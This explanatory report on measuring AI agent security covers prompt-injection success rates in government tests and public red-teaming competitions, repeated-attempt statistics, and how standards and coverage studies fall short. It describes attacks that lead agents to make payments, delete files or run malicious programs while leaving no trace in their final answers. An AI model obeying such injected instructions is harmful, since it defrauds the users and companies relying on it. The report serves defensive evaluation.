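The best-known demonstration that a score can mislead is a January 2025 evaluation by NIST's AI safety institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases.

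The institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so the attacks could not have been fitted to the test tasks. The strongest attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know a company's set-up in detail.

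The model is long out of date, so neither percentage describes a current product. But a longer test with the old attacks would have produced a more precise figure that was still misleading, as with the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

CAISI also tested five attacker goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to a ransom scheme in which the agent copies and deletes the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but it varied widely between goals. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious program were dangerous and often succeeded. For the invoice assistant, a vendor should likewise report fraudulent payments separately from false summaries.

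### Results from 2026

Much of the newer evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

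Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would know less, but the rates also include clumsy attempts by beginners, so a more skilled attacker could succeed more often. The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The last figure comes from another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

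| What counts as a trial | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt by any participant | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| A selected attack that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| A scenario, counted if any attempt in it succeeded | 35.1% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| One attempt with a "very strong" attack | 4.7% | The Decoder |

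A vendor could truthfully quote any of these, and the first would work best in an advertisement. The third is the most relevant to a company facing a persistent attacker.

Newer models do better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from July in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a figure of 5.5 per cent for the previous Claude Opus, 4.8. Anthropic published these results about its own model, although Gray Swan built the benchmark. The drop from 81 per cent in the 2025 test to 2 per cent here can't be read as improvement in agents, because the 2025 test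 used different tasks and attacks.

Vendors have been difficult to compare because they chose different tests. In the spring, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. By November, all three used the same Gray Swan benchmark, according to *AutoPI*. Buyers still need to check which attacks a figure covers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through the chat but a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content, which is how an attack would reach the invoice assistant.

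All these tests measure a model in a set-up whose tools and prompts differ from the buyer's. Gray Swan, which repeated its competition several times up to August 2026, has since moved closer to testing real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software in use.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another e-mail. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

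1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model resists 99 per cent of attacks, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true attack success rate may be above zero. Suppose testers run 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Treated as 129 independent trials, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000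 attacks without a success.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The table compares published results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate for one attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
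| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, probably because the published rates are averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an attempt succeeds 15 per cent of the time in one fifth of the scenarios and never in the others. The average for one attempt is 3 per cent, from which the formula predicts 37 per cent after 15 attempts. The actual result would be about 18 per cent, because attempts never succeed in the other four fifths. A company whose own task is in the weak fifth would face a risk of about 91 per cent.

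Repeating one attack prompt also succeeds less often than trying different prompts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this on one small open model. Attempts with different prompts were close to independent, and at least one of ten succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for ten copies of the same prompt. Testing one attack e-mail 300 times is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than testing 300 different attacks.

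An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises as he goes. Successful attacks can also be correlated between customers. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers and 1 per cent of attack wordings work. Most wordings will fail everywhere, rather than each working on ten customers, and one that works may work on hundreds of companies in the same week. In the competition, at least half of the attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again when the researchers reran them on the same model.

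An alternative is to measure how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for attempts to make models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no general method of defeating the two most secure models that cost less than an estimated $14,000. A thief would not spend that to steal one payment of €4,312, but might if the same method worked on all the vendor's customers. The figures do not cover prompt injection, though the same approach would suit it.

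### Collections of test prompts

A collection of attack prompts becomes less useful as a test once it is public, because developers can train a model to resist those specific prompts. This can happen by accident if the collection ends up in training text gathered from the web. The model then scores well on the test but may be no better at resisting new attacks. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security for this and similar reasons. He works for Gray Swan, which sells an alternative to fixed tests, but the jump from 11 to 81 per cent in CAISI's testing supports his argument.

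Publication can also help criminals. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore published their test software without most of the attack texts. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with the British and American government institutes. The public set contains 95 attacks on an open model, none of which worked on the closed models. This is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders cannot fully check a score that depends on secret prompts.

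The company needs the same caution with its own test e-mails. If the vendor can read them, it can tune the assistant to pass. ETSI's baseline has a rule on unauthorised access to test data, which covers theft but not a vendor that the company has given access.

China's basic safety standard for public generative AI services, which CSET translated, requires each provider to keep a fixed bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the standard's list of content risks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs questions the model should refuse and questions it should not, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

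A question bank is cheap, repeatable and gives a clear result, so if an assistant passes in March and fails in April, something has changed. But the provider writes its own bank and can prepare for it, and a pass mark of 90 per cent would be far too low for an agent that makes payments. The Chinese questions test what a model writes for its users and don't test whether a stranger's e-mail can control it.

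In adaptive testing, people or programs such as *AutoPI* change their attacks in response to what the agent does. Adaptive tests resemble real attacks more closely, but two teams can get very different results from the same agent. In Gray Swan's competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and the models would have looked safer without them. Each of the four most widely reusable groups of attacks came entirely from a different participant.

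A company can run a private, fixed set of tests after every change to catch old weaknesses that have come back, and pay for an adaptive test before the assistant first handles money.

### What an assessor examines

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a review of current practice, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people as possible subjects of conformity assessment. "Certified" on a vendor's website may refer to any of these, so buyers should first ask what the assessor examined.

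Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management system. The certification body reads the company's policies and risk assessments, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate usually runs for three years, with a smaller audit each year. Certification is already available, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies. One control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems, including the criteria it uses. The company chooses these criteria, and the auditor can check that they exist and that somebody applied them. A vendor that tests its assistant against ten old attacks, documents this and acts on the results may well satisfy the control.

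ETSI's specification TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026. It will apply to the AI system and the organisations behind it, and ETSI says it provides guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. A vendor that claims conformity with EN 304 223 should therefore be able to say who did the assessment and how.

The AI Standards Hub expects the baseline to make audit evidence easier to produce. Most of that evidence will be about process, because most provisions require an action, such as keeping an inventory, assessing a risk or running a test. Under Principle 9, operators must test a system before deployment with the developer's support, so the company with the invoice assistant has a testing duty of its own. The baseline recommends but does not require that developers share their findings with the operator. An assessor can confirm that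 both parties tested the system, but the baseline gives no attack success rate above which the system fails.

Evidence of process is still useful, because a vendor that tests every release and keeps records is more likely to notice a problem and fix it. But it doesn't show how well an agent withstands attack, as an attack test does.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
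| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor follows its own procedures for managing AI | Whether the assistant resists any attack |
| Assessment against EN 304 223 | The vendor and operator carried out the required steps | Whether their tests were hard enough |
| Published score for the model | How the model did against those attacks, in that set-up | How it does with the company's tools and prompts |
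| Adaptive test of the installed assistant | How it did against these testers, with this budget | Better attackers, and any later version |

### Pass marks and retesting

No widely used standard sets a maximum attack success rate for agents. The Chinese standard comes closest with its 90 per cent threshold, but that applies to content. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, but it does not specify the numbers.

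This is partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure agent security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes, ran a joint exercise on testing agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity to help build common practices. A pass mark of 1 per cent would also mean little unless the test specified which attacks to use, how many attempts to allow and what the attacker knows. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed by one measure in Gray Swan's competition and failed badly by another.

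Rules on retesting are a little more developed.

| Document | What must happen after a change |
|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Developers *should* run new security tests after major system updates; a changed setting requires a risk analysis |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company assesses its AI risks again when significant changes occur |
| SP 800-53, moderate baseline | The organisation verifies that the affected controls still work |
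| AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment |
| China's basic safety standard | The provider repeats its safety assessment after important model updates |

None of these clearly requires anyone to attack the invoice assistant again when its model, prompt or tools change. Replacing the model would probably count as a major update under EN 304 223, which only recommends a new test in that case. On a stricter reading, an updated assistant is a new release, which developers *shall* test. Adding a VAT tool calls for a risk assessment of the new component. Editing one sentence of the system prompt also calls for a risk analysis, but few vendors would treat it as a major update.

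*From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) concludes that agents need permanent statistical monitoring because providers may also update the underlying model. A buyer can make monitoring easier by insisting on a fixed model version and advance access to the next one. ETSI suggests that developers offer both to help operators evaluate changes.

The buyer can put the missing rules into the contract. It could require the vendor to rerun a private set of attacks after any change to the model, prompt or tools, and to pay outsiders to run an adaptive test once a year and after each change of model. The pass mark for false summaries can be a maximum rate, because testing will not eliminate them. No attack should succeed in causing a payment to an unapproved account, because the payment service's own code can block such payments.

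## How much of the threat list the frameworks cover

Buyers can write missing rules into a contract only after someone has identified them. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure these gaps by comparing frameworks with a list of threats and counting how many threats each framework addresses. They call the result *coverage*. It describes documents, so measuring it doesn't require attacking a system, as measuring an attack success rate does.

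### 193 threats and 16 frameworks

The largest comparison, from March 2026, covers systems in which several agents work together. The researchers collected technical descriptions of such systems and used a language model to help list what could go wrong. Experts then checked the list, with a single expert doing the first review. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories. The researchers scored 16 frameworks on each threat, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure.

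OWASP's agent security initiative, a set of five documents that includes its top 10 for agents, came first overall. The table shows which framework did best in each category. "Defense toolkit" is a guide to responsible generative AI from the US Department of Defense. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, which published a general framework for AI in 2023.

| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its average score |
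|---|---|---|---|
| Links between agents and tools | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, Defense toolkit and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | Defense toolkit | 1.68 |
| Abuse of trust between agents | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
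| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

The weakest categories, averaged over all 16 frameworks, were non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Non-determinism means that the same input can lead to different actions. The invoice assistant might handle a Hartmann invoice correctly on Monday and misread an identical one on Tuesday, so a single successful check is little evidence that it is reliable. Most frameworks rest on the older assumption that a system that passed a check will behave the same way next time.

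Five threats scored 1 in every framework. Three involve the planning methods Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of steps, and hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller ones by fixed rules. The fourth exploits an agent's efforts to save resources. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, so it is hard to see how any document could offer a specific countermeasure to it. The researchers consider these five the most urgent work for future frameworks, but a company whose assistant plans by writing text, as most do, can probably ignore the three about planning methods.

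### Where 65.3 per cent comes from

A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2. OWASP scored 2 on 98 threats and 3 on 28, so its coverage is

(98 + 28) / 193 = 65.3 per cent

The other 67 threats scored 1. This formula gives a vague hint the same weight as a detailed countermeasure, and the ranking changes if only direct countermeasures count. The table gives both figures for eight of the frameworks. The numbers of threats are calculated from the published percentages and averages. ATFAA/SHIELD is a threat model for agents by two authors at Amazon Web Services. The accountability framework comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The Defense Innovation Unit is part of the Department of Defense and buys commercial technology.

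| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Coverage | Threats scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agent initiative | 126 | 65.3% | 28 |
| Defense toolkit | 120 | 62.2% | 9 |
| ATFAA/SHIELD | 120 | 62.2% | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 | 52.8% | 19 |
| ENISA framework | 98 | 50.8% | 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 94 | 48.7% | 10 |
| Accountability framework | 79 | 40.9% | 0 |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 12 | 6.2% | 0 |

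The accountability framework shows how generous a score of 2 can be. It dates from 2021, before agents of this kind existed, and consists of management practices and questions for auditors. The researchers write that it contains no specific technical controls, yet they count it as covering two fifths of the threats to multi-agent systems. They also found no guidance on prompt injection in ENISA's framework, which they count as covering just over half.

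The averages are also misleading because the scale starts at 1, so a document that covers none of the threats would still score 1.0. The average of 1.231 for non-determinism may look like two fifths of the maximum, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it would be about 12. Data leakage would score 17, and memory poisoning, the best-covered category, only 29. OWASP's overall average of 1.80 would become 40.

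The study's abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which contradicts the 65.3 per cent. If that were so, OWASP could cover at most 96 threats, half of the whole list, but it covers 126. The category averages also contradict the abstract. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 identity threats, and scores run from 1 to 3, so it must have scored at least 2 on 11 or more of them, which is a majority.

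A caption in the study suggests that the researchers were describing the typical framework, which is compatible with a good score for OWASP. According to the caption, no category's average over the 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, which the researchers treat as the level at which most frameworks give meaningful guidance. But 1.6 is an arbitrary threshold. An average of 1.578, as for memory poisoning, could mean that anywhere from 29 to 58 per cent of the scores were 2 or higher, depending on how many were 3.

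### How far to trust the list

The percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided each kind of threat, because every entry counts equally. A language model can easily produce ten variants of one threat, and each variant then counts as a separate entry. Injection has seven entries and non-determinism has 34, so a framework that dealt perfectly with injection and nothing else would score 3.6 per cent. Injection deserves far more weight than that for the invoice assistant, which reads strangers' e-mails and can make payments.

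The researchers acknowledge that their entries are plausible attacks derived from system descriptions and need not correspond to confirmed weaknesses in any product. This is normal for threat modelling and helps designers think ahead. However, the 65.3 per cent figure is a share of conceivable threats, so it does not measure a share of the actual danger.

They also grouped the categories by phase. OWASP averaged 2.05 on design and 1.64 on operation, and MITRE ATLAS also scored higher on design than on operation. The Defense toolkit had the highest average on operation, at 1.65. The grouping is debatable because it puts memory poisoning under development. An agent that takes notes from its e-mail can also poison its memory during operation.

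The frameworks differ greatly in size and purpose. OWASP's entry is five documents, and NIST's combines the AI Risk Management Framework with its separate taxonomy of attacks. The NSA's is a single information sheet on data security, so a low score on threats to communication between agents was inevitable and does not mean that the sheet covers data security badly.

The comparison omits most of the documents an auditor could apply to the invoice assistant. It leaves out ETSI's EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and the joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes security agencies came out too late to be included. Four of the 16 frameworks it does include come from the US Department of Defense.

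Another set of ratings shows how much the scores depend on who assigns them. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists and industry guidelines with Cisco's own new framework, rating each "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven points. Cisco's framework got a "yes" on all seven, and no other framework got more than one "yes". Cisco sells security products, and several of the seven points, such as coverage of the whole life cycle and of multiple agents, were also design goals for its framework, so it was almost certain to score highest.

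The two comparisons contradict each other on ATLAS. Chang and colleagues gave it a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, while the March study ranked it best of 16 on the abuse of trust between agents. Both sets of scores are the researchers' own judgements, so a buyer who sees a coverage figure in a vendor's brochure should ask for the threat list and the scoring rule before comparing it with any other figure.

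### An earlier audit of three frameworks

An older audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), started with the guidance documents rather than the threats. It examined three documents line by line for instructions that could weaken security if followed as written. The documents were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI written for the European Commission.

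Five researchers read the texts independently. They recorded each problematic passage, discarded findings they could not agree on, and rated the rest for likelihood and severity. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the findings, mostly the serious ones, and a reviewed finding was kept if at least three of them accepted it.

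The audit found 136 concerns. A typical one is that NIST doesn't define "acceptable limits", so two companies could interpret the phrase very differently. The researchers scored the risk of each concern by multiplying its likelihood (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4), and built several indices from the scores.

| Framework | Concerns | Average risk score, out of 20 | Attack vector index | Published share of high-risk concerns | Share according to the audit's risk ratings |
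|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.30 | 80.00% | 63.3% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 75.00% | 60.7% |

The audit calculates its figure of 69.23 per cent for NIST's framework by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns found. The abstract describes this figure as the share of risks that the framework leaves unaddressed. However, the researchers never compared the framework with a list of threats, so the figure does not measure how many threats it omits.

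The shares also don't match the ratings reported for each document. NIST's framework had 49 serious concerns out of 78, or 62.8 per cent, but the discussion gives another figure, 56.41 per cent. The three shares are almost equal when calculated from the ratings, and the ICO toolkit no longer looks clearly worse than the others.

Two of the indices have misleading names. One measures each root cause's share of the total risk, where a root cause is something like vague wording or a missing procedure. The shares add up to 1, so they always average 0.25 for a document with four root causes and 0.33 for one with three. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports these averages and treats ALTAI's 0.33 as a sign of greater weakness, but ALTAI's average is higher only because it has three root causes instead of four.

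The attack vector index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. It is high when most concerns have the same root cause, as in ALTAI, where 19 of the 28 are about missing procedures. A document with one trivial concern would get the maximum of 1. The index therefore can't support the audit's conclusion that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack.

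The individual findings are more useful than the indices because an editor could rewrite the 136 passages. But they contain little about agents. The three documents date from 2020 to 2023, and the work ended in May 2024, six months before the Model Context Protocol appeared and well before OWASP's list for agents. The researchers also acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards, but object to organisations using them as such.

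### Do the rules have to mention agents?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, use a much simpler test of coverage, which is whether a framework mentions agents or autonomous systems at all. They report that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act do not, but give no source. The claim may be right about the word "agent", but it is too strong about autonomy. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST's framework uses nearly the same words. An annex to the Act also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the criteria for classing a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

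The Act covers agents even though it does not use the word "agent". The invoice assistant meets the Act's definition of an AI system whatever its vendor calls it. Supporters of technology-neutral rules value this because such rules cover products that nobody had thought of when the legislators wrote them, and still apply when terminology changes. American federal agencies had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" this autumn, but a rule about preventing unauthorised payments needed no revision.

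Zhang and colleagues reply that agents have properties the older rules were not written for. An agent chooses its tools as it works, an early error can spread through a long plan, its memory can be manipulated, and it can hand work to other agents until nobody is clearly accountable. They see no settled answer to who is liable if a task passes through a chain of connected tools and causes harm. A general duty to keep a system secure applies to all of this, but the company and its auditor have to work out what the duty requires.

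Both sides have a point, because much supposedly neutral wording assumes an older technology. "Pay only approved accounts" applies equally well to a clerk, a spreadsheet and an agent, but "Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data" excludes a false note in an agent's memory. The March study found the same problem in the Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity, which maps threats to a general catalogue of controls. The guide's integrity checks detect altered files, so they would miss a tool description that was malicious from the start.

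Guides written specifically for agents don't necessarily cover more of the threats either. In the March study, Google's guide to secure agents covered 44.0 per cent of them, less than ENISA's general framework from 2023. The difference may reflect the scoring as much as the guides themselves.

The Five Eyes agencies take a middle position. According to CyberScoop, their central message is that agents do not need an entirely new security discipline. But the agencies wrote a long document solely about agents, which ends by calling for evaluations designed for them, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In practice, the security department that already manages passwords and suppliers would also manage the invoice assistant, with additional instructions for what is new about it.

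Those instructions came fairly quickly by past standards. Zhang and colleagues count 14 months from the release of the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to Singapore's framework for agents in January 2026, compared with about six years for SQL injection and four for internet-connected devices. The comparison is loose because they measured each delay to a different kind of document. Fourteen months is still a long time for a product that companies were already connecting to their bank accounts.

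### What a coverage score can show

A coverage score measures the breadth of a text. A company that wants a checklist so that its designers don't forget memory poisoning or forged messages between agents could reasonably start with OWASP, which scored 65.3 per cent. Standards writers can also use the scores to find neglected subjects. Non-determinism would probably still be among the most neglected under a different scoring rule.

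The score does not measure whether a recommended control works. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve published defences they attacked, yet a framework that recommended one of those defences in detail could score 3 for injection. Conversely, a short document might contain only one rule, that software outside the model must check every payee against the supplier records. It would cover very few of the 193 threats but would protect an accounts department from most of the thefts it is likely to face.

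The score also doesn't measure whether anyone follows the advice. OWASP's documents have the highest coverage but impose no obligations, while an auditor can hold a vendor to even a single "shall" requirement in EN 304 223 if the contract requires compliance with it.

A company can learn more by checking one threat at a time. For an e-mail that tries to change Hartmann's bank account, it would ask which document describes the attack, whether anything obliges the vendor to prevent it, whether the payment service actually rejects an unknown account, and when somebody last tested that. Coverage studies help answer the first question. Someone with a test account can answer the last two in an afternoon.
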